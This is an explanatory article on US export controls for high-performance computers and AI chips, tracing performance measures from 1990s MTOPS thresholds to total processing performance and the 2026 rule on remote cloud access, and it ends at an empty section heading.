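# Export controls on remote access to computing power, and the lessons of the supercomputer thresholds

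## What computer export controls are and why rented computers escape them

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or know-how out of a country. Usually the seller must get a licence from its government before shipping, and the government may refuse. States control weapons this way, as well as dual-use goods, which are commercial products with military applications. They have treated powerful computers as dual-use goods since the Cold War. Since 2022 the United States has applied similar controls to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

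Regulators have mostly defined a powerful computer by how many arithmetic operations it can carry out each second. Exporting a computer above a set threshold requires a licence for some or all destinations. US officials raised the threshold repeatedly in the 1990s as ordinary machines overtook it. AI chips add another difficulty, because a company barred from buying them can rent their computing power ("compute") over the internet from a data center in another country. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to such rentals.

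### The parts of a control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American controls on dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Reagan administration separated this work from the department's export promotion office in 1985. Exporters themselves must work out, before shipping, whether a sale needs a licence. BIS (2020) tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will use it for.

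To classify an item, the exporter consults the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product a classification number and a technical description. For a computer or chip, the description includes the performance threshold. Advanced AI chips fall under number 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks the classification against a chart of countries. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

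Some restrictions depend on the recipient or the purpose, whatever the product. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and a sale to one of them can need a licence even if the same sale to another buyer would not. Restrictions on purpose, called end-use controls, grew in importance after the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces them to a George H. W. Bush administration initiative against the spread of chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

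Under the 1996 computer export rules, officials placed each country in one of four tiers based on its record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States and the risk that goods would be passed on (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The rules set performance thresholds in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

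| Tier | Countries | When an export needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canada, Western Europe, Australia, Mexico, Japan, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia, South Africa, several former Eastern bloc states | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia and other former Soviet republics, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and uses; above 7,000 for anyone |
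| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, and officials presumed they would refuse |

So an Indian university and an Indian missile laboratory could order the same 5,000 MTOPS machine, and only the laboratory's order would need a licence. The rule worked only if the seller could tell the two buyers apart.

When a company applies for an export license, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application alongside Commerce. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Disagreements can go through three committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. The process is supposed to finish within 90 days, not counting any review by the President. A refused applicant can appeal on the ground that foreign suppliers already sell a comparable product in sufficient quantity, a provision that reflects how little a control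 on freely available goods achieves.

Whether an export application succeeds depends largely on the policy officials use to review it. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that moved applications to send certain chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The chips had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 qualified. US chipmakers have since won approval to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, the Associated Press reported in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits to China.

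End-use controls also depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR's definition of knowledge, as BIS set it out in a 2004 notice, covers not only certainty about a circumstance but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness when someone disregards known facts or avoids learning them. US anti-bribery law uses the same concept, according to a post on NYU's compliance blog.

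Suppose a chipmaker sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sends them on to a Chinese weapons institute. If nothing about the order looked odd, the chipmaker has probably not broken an end-use control. If the distributor had no data center and would not say where the servers were going, the chipmaker may well have. This knowledge standard protects honest sellers, but it also leaves considerable room for sellers who avoid asking questions. BIS publishes lists of warning signs that oblige companies to make some inquiries, but the Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that the standard still limits companies' liability for what happens to their products.

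### Why governments control computers

The United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee, known as CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members shared a list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports. In 1984 Japan and the United States, then the two main makers of supercomputers, added their own agreement to cover sales to countries outside the Communist world. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and by 1996 its members and other states had negotiated a looser agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Participating states agree on lists and report their sales to each other, but each decides for itself what to license, so one can make a sale that another has just refused. An American restriction therefore binds foreign suppliers only as far as US law can reach them or their own governments match it.

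The military case for controlling computers rested on nuclear weapons design, codebreaking and encryption, and battlefield management, where commanders must combine data from many sources at once. McLoughlin and Fergusson qualify the nuclear argument. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and by the early 2000s an ordinary commercial computer was enough to design a basic weapon. Simulated explosions are also of little use without data and software from real tests, which the few countries that have them guard closely. Supercomputers mainly helped states that had already tested, because they could refine their warheads with fewer explosions, or none, and so hide their progress. Among buyers, China worried Washington most, since better simulation might have helped it build smaller warheads and put several on one missile.

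For AI chips the stated aim is similar but the scope is wider. BIS's stated purpose in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS named weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms among the dangers of advanced models. (The 2026 document uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", under an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary.) The Congressional Research Service also describes a commercial motive, which is to keep the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of rival capabilities.

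The change of purpose affects what a control has to stop. A single supercomputer in a weapons laboratory was a problem. With AI the concern is frontier compute, meaning enough chips of high enough quality to train or run the most capable models of the day, and a handful of chips falls far short of that. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), by Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the example of a Chinese customer with some 2,300 leading chips, which is enough to adapt an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Controls on AI chips therefore have to limit the total computing power a user has, and it makes little difference to that total whether the user owns the chips.

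### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider is a company that owns or operates computers and rents out their use. Some providers rent finished software, such as email or a chatbot. Others rent the machines themselves, which is called infrastructure as a service and is the kind that matters here. The provider buys servers, installs them in a data center, and connects them to the internet. A customer opens an account and receives login details for, say, a thousand chips linked by a fast network. The customer uploads its own data and programs, runs them for an hour or for several months, and copies the results back. The main result of a training run is the trained model, a file of numbers that the customer can then run on other machines.

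The customer may never learn which rack ran its programs, and for most work it doesn't need to know. Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, still need chips on site, but that rented compute is more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. These last two uses are a large part of what the chip controls were meant to prevent.

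### The buyer who may not buy

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's leading product, in a data center in Indonesia. According to Tan, the company was training AI systems for finance and science. A company like this could get such chips in more than one way.

It could order them for delivery to Shanghai, but the seller would need a licence and would not get one, because China is in Country Group D:5 and the chips are far above the threshold. It could set up an Indonesian subsidiary to buy them, but BIS closed that route in November 2023. Since then, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered there, wherever the company itself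 is located. Exporters later asked whether the requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

The Shanghai company could instead rent. At the time, BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement on chip exports to Indonesia for buyers with no Chinese parent, so an operator of that kind could import the chips there and sell the Shanghai company access to them. The chips would cross a border once, on their way to a permitted owner. After that, only instructions, data and results would pass between Shanghai and Indonesia.

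Export law did not clearly cover these rentals. The EAR's main definition of an export, in *§ 734.13 Export* (2025), is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a machine in Indonesia, nothing leaves the United States and the machine does not change hands. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that BIS did not treat the rental itself as an export either. The bill it discusses would let BIS regulate remote access, meaning the use of a computer over a network without possessing it. Tan wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were perfectly legal even when the data center was inside the United States. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls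 those claims contestable.

INF Tech was a small customer. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan also reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 chips. Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States as well, though there is less evidence of this. Tan suspects that they prefer third countries because American intelligence agencies can see more of what happens inside the United States.

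BIS (2026) presented its November rule as aligning the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments. Earlier limits on computing power, the supercomputer thresholds, broke down for reasons that were not all specific to the 1990s. Ordinary computers came to exceed the thresholds, buyers linked small computers to do the work of a large one, and inspectors struggled to find out who was using a machine once it had left the country. Would controls on rented computing power have the same weaknesses?

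Renting could also give a government more control over how a computer is used than a sale does. A seller has little hold over a computer once it is sold, whereas a cloud provider keeps the machine, bills the customer, and can close the account. Providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, but Tan writes that they have the technical means to do so. Customers can try to avoid detection by hiding ownership behind shell companies, using networks that disguise their location, or splitting one large job among several data centers.

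## How a computer's power is turned into a number the law can use

An exporter has to classify a computer before shipping it, often before anyone has run a program on it, so the performance number comes from the machine's design. Engineers use the specifications to work out how many operations it could complete each second if nothing slowed it down. Real programs run below that theoretical peak, sometimes far below.

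US regulators have used three measures of computing power. Composite theoretical performance, in MTOPS, covered computers from 1991 to 2006. Adjusted peak performance replaced it and still applies to general-purpose computers. Total processing performance (TPP) has covered AI chips since 2023. The three differ mainly in how they account for the length of the numbers a computer processes. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits and a 16-bit number only three or four, but a chip can process several short numbers with the time and circuitry needed for one long number.

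### Composite theoretical performance

The MTOPS formula appeared at the end of Category 4, the computer chapter of the Commerce Control List. It has three steps and starts from the "computing element", a circuit that does arithmetic.

1. Find each element's rate, R, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind that scientific programs mostly use, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is quicker. Whole-number additions count for a third as much.
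2. Multiply R by a word-length factor, L = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96). L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The exporter uses whichever length gives the highest result.
3. Add the elements together, counting the fastest in full and the rest at a discount. Elements that share a memory count at 0.75. Where they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, the second to the 32nd count at up to 0.75, the next 32 at 0.60, those up to the 256th at 0.45 and any beyond that at 0.30.

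Suppose a simple processor runs at 500 MHz and completes one 64-bit addition in each clock cycle. An addition takes 0.002 microseconds, so R is 500, L is 1 and the rating is 500 MTOPS. Four of these processors with shared memory are rated at 500 + (3 × 0.75 × 500), or 1,625 MTOPS. A machine with 256 of them, joined by fast channels, is rated at 64,925 MTOPS, about half of the 128,000 that simple addition would give. If the same 256 processors were in separate computers on an office network, the exporter would not add them up, and each computer would be rated at 500 MTOPS.

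The word-length factor caused trouble first. In the late 1990s, makers of cheap desktop processors added circuits for sound and video that split one long operation into several short ones. A chip that can do either two 64-bit or four 32-bit additions per cycle at 500 MHz rates 1,000 MTOPS on the long numbers but 1,333 on the short ones, and the higher figure counted. When BIS abandoned the formula in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it estimated that this had overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

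The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that government experts and manufacturers already considered MTOPS invalid. The report called the measure "heavily, if not exclusively, dependent on the clock rate". MTOPS left out how long a processor waits for data from memory, how processors connect to one another, and how fast data moves inside the machine. These factors matter because a processor cannot calculate with data it has not yet received.

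The auditors were right about memory, but the text of the formula suggests that they overstated the point about clock rate, since a chip that did more operations per cycle did earn a higher rating. The formula also took some account of interconnection. It reduced the credit for processors joined by channels slower than 20 megabytes per second, but waived the reduction for the first dozen processors if they were reasonably fast. The same chapter controlled equipment for linking computers only above 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than sixty times the speed at which the reduction stopped. Two machines could therefore have very different internal networks and the same rating.

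GAO also reported a test of the measure against real machines. Officials, manufacturers and academics met under Defense Department auspices in December 1997 and found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of 2, because designs varied so much. A computer rated just under a threshold might outperform one rated well above it. The group still thought MTOPS usable for single processors, and recommended re-examining any measure every two years. By 2000, representatives of three computer companies were calling MTOPS archaic.

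### Adjusted peak performance

Defense and Energy Department officials reviewed the controls in 2004 and concluded that they should concentrate on a small class of expensive, specially built machines. The most important were vector supercomputers. An ordinary, or scalar, processor performs one operation per instruction, while a vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits many military simulations. Under MTOPS, racks of cheap scalar chips had scored as high as these machines. Japan and the United States proposed a replacement for MTOPS, which the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in December 2005.

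The new formula is much shorter:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is how many trillion additions and multiplications on 64-bit or longer numbers a processor can complete per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. BIS chose the weights after comparing each type of machine's speed with its peak, both on real applications and on Linpack, a standard test in which the machine solves a large set of equations. It described the 0.3 as a rough approximation.

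BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates ratings for a series of commercial machines. An AMD Opteron processor of the time ran at 2.6 GHz and completed two 64-bit operations per cycle, for a speed of 0.0052 teraflops, or 0.00156 WT after weighting. Each processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, ran at 1.13 GHz and completed sixteen operations per cycle. Its raw speed was about three and a half times the Opteron's, but vector processors get a heavier weight, so its rating was 0.0163 WT, about ten times the Opteron's.

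Whether an exporter counted processors together still depended on the network between them. Cray's XT3 joined thousands of Opterons through a network of Cray's own design. With 4,096 of them, it rated 6.39 WT, far above the licensing level of 0.75 WT. The same 4,096 processors in four-processor servers, joined by ordinary Ethernet, rated 0.00624 WT, because the exporter counted only one server.

The new measure was easier to use because most exporters could calculate it from published data sheets. MTOPS had sometimes required trade secrets, and experts had disagreed about the result even when they had them. But the new measure did not resolve the complaint about memory. BIS had considered formulas that included the speed of memory or interconnections, but rejected them because they raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data. Instead, the two weights stood in for all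 memory and interconnection delays, so an exporter of scalar machines used 0.3 whether the memory was fast or slow.

The larger weakness appeared when concern shifted from computers used for simulation to computers used to train AI. Rounding errors accumulate over the long chains of calculation needed to simulate a warhead or an aircraft, so engineers want 64-bit numbers. Training an AI model adjusts billions of values in small, approximate steps and tolerates a good deal of rounding, so developers use 16-bit or shorter numbers and get many more operations out of the same chip. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and nearly 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The calculation counts only the 64-bit figure, which gives the chip about 20 WT.

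A chip without any 64-bit arithmetic rates zero, however fast it is at AI work. BIS had dropped short-number arithmetic from the rating in 2006 to stop cheap desktop chips from looking like supercomputers. That was a sensible choice at the time, but AI developers came to rely on the operations it dropped. BIS did foresee the shape of the hardware. One of the worked examples in its guide is a hypothetical server with an attached chip containing 64 arithmetic engines running in parallel, which BIS rated, like everything else, on 64-bit arithmetic.

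### The 2022 chip rule and its loophole

For AI chips, then, BIS needed a measure that counted calculations on short numbers. Its first attempt, in October 2022, covered only chips that reached two thresholds. The first was for processing speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, and was set at 4,800. The second was for the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, and was set at 600 gigabytes per second.

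The rule included the second condition because large models are too big to train on one chip. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results, and chips with slow links spend more of their time waiting. Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, scored 4,992 on the first condition and exactly 600 on the second, so it met both conditions and fell under the rule.

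Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but ran its links at 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same with the H100, producing a Chinese version called the H800 with links at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Neither Chinese version needed a licence under the new measure. The slower links hampered users, but less than the rule's designers had presumably hoped. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and described how its engineers had reduced traffic between chips.

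In October 2023 BIS removed the link speed from the definition. One commenter had objected that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS rejected the criticism, but after long consultation with its technical advisory committees it rewrote the chip entry to make the calculation simpler. The rewritten entry used two numbers, TPP and performance density.

### Total processing performance

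AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The formula counts each such step as two operations:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Data sheets already count each step as two operations, so in practice an exporter multiplies the published speed in teraflops by the bit length. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest applies. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but that speed does not count.

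The H100's 989.5 teraflops at 16 bits give a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The H200, its successor, has the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data center services company Introl, lists AMD's MI325X at 1,300 teraflops at 16 bits and a TPP of 20,800.

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (teraflops) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
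| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,500 | about 40,000 | 8.0 |

If a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its TPP stays the same, whereas its MTOPS rating would have risen by a third. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, without the discounts that MTOPS applied. The November 2026 rule on rented compute uses this total, with a limit of 12,000,000.

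Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced manufacturing processes. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips, each under the TPP limit. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A quarter of an H100, sold as a small chip, would have a quarter of the TPP but the same density, so the rule would still cover it.

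Nvidia designed its next product for China, the H20, around the new thresholds. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more needed a licence, or at least a notice to BIS, even at quite low densities. Chips with a lower TPP faced these requirements only if their density reached 3.2. The H20 falls just under both limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its density is low because its silicon is the same size as the H100's but lacks most of the arithmetic capacity.

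The 2023 definition set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its working data, so the H20 could move 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that a higher TPP makes training faster and cheaper, while more memory bandwidth allows larger models and more efficient use of the chips. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, because the chip has to read through the model's values again for each new piece of text it produces. For this kind of work, the H20 could compete with chips that Chinese companies were not allowed to buy.

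Comparisons between chips depend heavily on the measure. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly the ratio of their total processing performance (TPP), 6.7 to 1, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth.

### Counting memory

In 2000, according to GAO, a Defense Department computing office was considering memory bandwidth as a control measure that could separate specialised supercomputers from ordinary machines. The US government applied the idea to AI chips in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

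BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the regulations themselves in January 2026. For certain sales to China, officials now look at a chip's "total DRAM bandwidth" as well as its TPP. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and the figure covers both memory chips in the same package as the processor and those mounted separately. BIS also anticipated that makers might relabel connections, so any connection to memory that a maker leaves out of the figure for links between chips must be counted in the figure for memory.

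A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips and confirm the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the link speed and the amount of memory in the package. The applicant must also explain any change in the product's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to export an altered version under an old name. These checks are stronger than the exporter's own calculations, on which the MTOPS system largely relied. The memory figure affects only how officials review an application, and whether a company has to apply still depends on TPP and density.

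The bandwidth limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the MI325X as a chip that falls within both this limit and the TPP limit, though it is only about one per cent below the TPP limit. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit an existing product.

### Why makers design to the line

According to the 2006 BIS guide, a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number. All three measures come close to meeting these requirements. The guide omits two requirements that mattered in practice: the number should track performance on the work the government is worried about, and a maker should not be able to lower it easily.

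These aims conflict. The surest way to learn what a machine can do is to run real programs on it, but the result then depends on software. An industry and government advisory committee that considered Linpack as an alternative to MTOPS noted that the score changed with the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Counting processors looked easier, but the committee found no agreement on what a processor was. It also rejected a ratio based on power consumption, because two equally fast computers could score differently if one was housed in a larger box.

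Some industry representatives told GAO that designers could get around the intent of any specific benchmark the government set. They had an interest in saying so, but the A800, the H800 and the H20 support their claim. A maker may be barred from selling a chip slightly above the threshold in a very large market but free to sell one slightly below it, so it will give up a little of whatever the formula counts and keep everything else. The A800 had slower links between chips, and the H20 had less arithmetic capacity but plenty of memory.

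Computer makers in the 1990s had less need to adjust their products to the thresholds, since the thresholds kept rising to meet them. A better formula can still force a maker to give up more performance to comply. Nvidia at first only had to reduce the link speed of the H100 and could keep all of its arithmetic capacity, but to get under the 2023 limits it had to give up about 85 per cent of that capacity on a chip of the same size.

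## Why performance thresholds go out of date

A threshold that is too low covers machines on sale everywhere, which buyers will get with or without a licence. One that is too high exempts machines powerful enough for the military work that the government wants to hinder. Regulators therefore have to set the threshold above the performance of widely available computers but below the level needed for that military work. Ordinary computers improve every year, which raises the lower limit. If the upper limit stays the same, the range between them shrinks until no threshold can meet both requirements.

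Three Stanford University researchers, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, applied this reasoning to computers in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned. Clinton administration officials drew on it when writing the four-tier rules of 1996.

### The floor and the ceiling

The Stanford researchers called a computer uncontrollable when tracking it took more effort than government and industry were willing to make. According to GAO's 1998 summary of the study, they considered the computer's power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its physical size, the number sold, whether the maker sold it directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. Tracking became difficult once somewhere between 200 and several thousand units had been sold. The researchers estimated that a model became uncontrollable after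 about two years on the open market, partly because its first owners were by then replacing it and the maker no longer knew where the old machines went.

On that basis the researchers judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and that the floor would reach 7,000 by 1997. They based the ceiling on American national security programs, many of which used computers of about 7,000 MTOPS or of 10,000 and above. The usable range was therefore already narrow when the administration chose 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in the third tier. The 2,000 MTOPS level for military buyers was well below the researchers' floor, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

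GAO thought the floor was poorly supported, because the researchers had produced no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not estimated what control would cost. GAO's market survey found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers, which had to obey American controls, dominated overseas sales. Their competitors were Japanese, German and British companies whose governments had similar controls. The computers that Russia, China and India built themselves had limited capabilities. Much of the worldwide supply therefore consisted of American machines, and each American decision to stop requiring export licenses for them made them easier to get.

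The ceiling had a different weakness. The study covered only American military uses, because the US government did not systematically collect data on what other countries did with such computers. Energy Department scientists had information on how those countries could use them in nuclear weapons work, but officials left it out of the decision. The department did not finish its study of the question until June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds changed. It expected China's nuclear program to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned all tests. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear devices the month before, and the department thought the test data might now help them make better use of computers of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The new data had therefore lowered the ceiling for those two countries.

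In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott published a second study, with Patrick Homer, that listed American military programs and the computers used for them. Officials could check a proposed threshold against the list, but the three warned that MTOPS ratings were only a rough guide to what a program needed. Engineers use whatever computer they have. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22 fighter, which was designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000.

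### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table gives the level above which an export needed a licence. From 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in the third tier.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase on the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
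| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The doubling time between 1996 and 2002 follows from three steps:

- 190,000 ÷ 7,000 = 27.1, the total increase
- log₂ 27.1 = 4.76, the number of doublings
- 72 months ÷ 4.76 = 15.1 months for each doubling

The threshold for military buyers rose even more steeply at first, from 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 6,500 after the 1999 change. In August 2000 the administration abolished this separate threshold and applied 28,000 MTOPS to everyone in the tier.

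Officials justified the August 2000 threshold with a forecast. According to GAO, the fastest mass-market processor at the time was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn. Officials expected eight-processor servers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. They set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, just above those servers, arguing that nobody could control a product that companies would soon make by the tens of thousands each month.

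Officials set the 2002 threshold by the same method but based it on a larger server. Intel's new Itanium processor was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them came close to the new threshold of 190,000. The best mass-market processor had roughly doubled in speed since the summer of 2000, while the threshold had risen almost sevenfold. Most of the difference came from the size of server that officials were willing to call ordinary, which had grown from eight processors to 32.

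The law also made it hard to keep the thresholds current. From 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a third-tier country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the President could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting six months. If computers double in power every 15 months, they improve by about a third in six months (2^(6/15) = 1.32), so a notification level that matched the market when it was announced was out of date before it took effect. The licensing level could change at once, so after August 2000 exporters could sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence but still had to give notice, because the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February.

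Allies raised their thresholds more slowly than the United States. In 1993 the United States raised the level in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own level only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 without first seeking agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose other members stayed at 28,000. State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to win agreement on other controls.

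In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favoured ending controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard existed for them, and that he kept them only because the law required it. At the same time he raised the threshold to 85,000 and merged the first two tiers.

### GAO's objections and the industry's case

The same law required the President to justify each increase in a report to Congress covering to what extent other countries could supply computers with performance between the old and new levels, all the potential military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found every justification it reviewed from 2000 to 2006 inadequate.

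The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses. The 1998 Stanford list contained 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of these ran between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the change had just freed from control. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had drawn on three of the list's ten categories because they lacked the staff to do their own review. They had also written that there was little danger of most countries putting such computers to military use. The researchers who compiled the list had asked the US national security agencies which countries could do so, and received few answers.

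GAO checked the claim about supply for the 2002 increase by calling the manufacturers. The President's report had named ten companies that would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002, but in May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans, because there was little software for servers of that size and few customers. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and its officials said that industry had made its case informally.

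The 2002 report covered the military side in less depth. Defense officials told GAO that the level was based on the market and on their view of what they could control. Computers at or below the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. In 2001 an Energy Department agency had concluded that Chinese weapons designers would get significant use out of an effective 10,000 MTOPS, far below the new threshold. In 2006 the government adopted a new formula and a new threshold, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the President had not fully addressed the three points.

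Computer makers argued that controls on mass-market goods achieve nothing except lost sales. Before the 2002 change, industry representatives told Defense officials that Itanium servers would flood the market, that China was the most important market in the long term, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed at 85,000. There was also a security argument, that export revenue paid for the research that kept American companies ahead and that the armed forces increasingly bought commercial technology.

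The sales at stake were small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It refused only one, and six of those it approved were for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year. American exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million in 2004, about 3 per cent of all American exports of those goods. Industry's argument was about future sales, however, so these figures do not show how much a control would have cost later.

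The State Department accepted that the 2002 justification had gaps but thought its conclusion was right, because buyers could link small computers into large ones. GAO's criticism holds up well on the quality of the analysis and on timing, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep the old levels. Within eight years of the 1996 rules, many desktop computers exceeded 7,000 MTOPS, the level that had required a licence for export to China.

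### AI chips that outgrow the threshold

Leading AI chips have improved about as fast as computers did in the 1990s. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, total processing performance (TPP) rose eightfold, doubling about every 16 months.

The MTOPS thresholds became obsolete because ordinary machines improved. A better leading chip does not by itself make a threshold obsolete, since the rule exists to catch such chips. There are signs that ordinary products are also catching up with the AI chip threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300 when BIS issued its 2023 rule, which put it above the main threshold of 4,800 from the start. Nvidia then produced a slightly slower card for China. If the licensing level stays fixed, more consumer products will cross it and, judging by the 1990s, BIS will have to raise it or write exceptions for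 them.

Data center chips have mixed results on the Stanford researchers' tests. They are hard to track because they are small and sell in enormous numbers, often through server makers and distributors. But very few companies design them, and a useful quantity costs many millions of dollars and needs a data center.

Foreign supply has also changed since the 1990s, when the alternative suppliers were mostly in allied countries with controls of their own. Now Chinese chipmakers compete for the customers that American companies are not allowed to serve. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips as already dominating the market there. The MTOPS record doesn't show how a threshold fares when the country it targets builds a substitute at scale.

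### Governments that relax the controls

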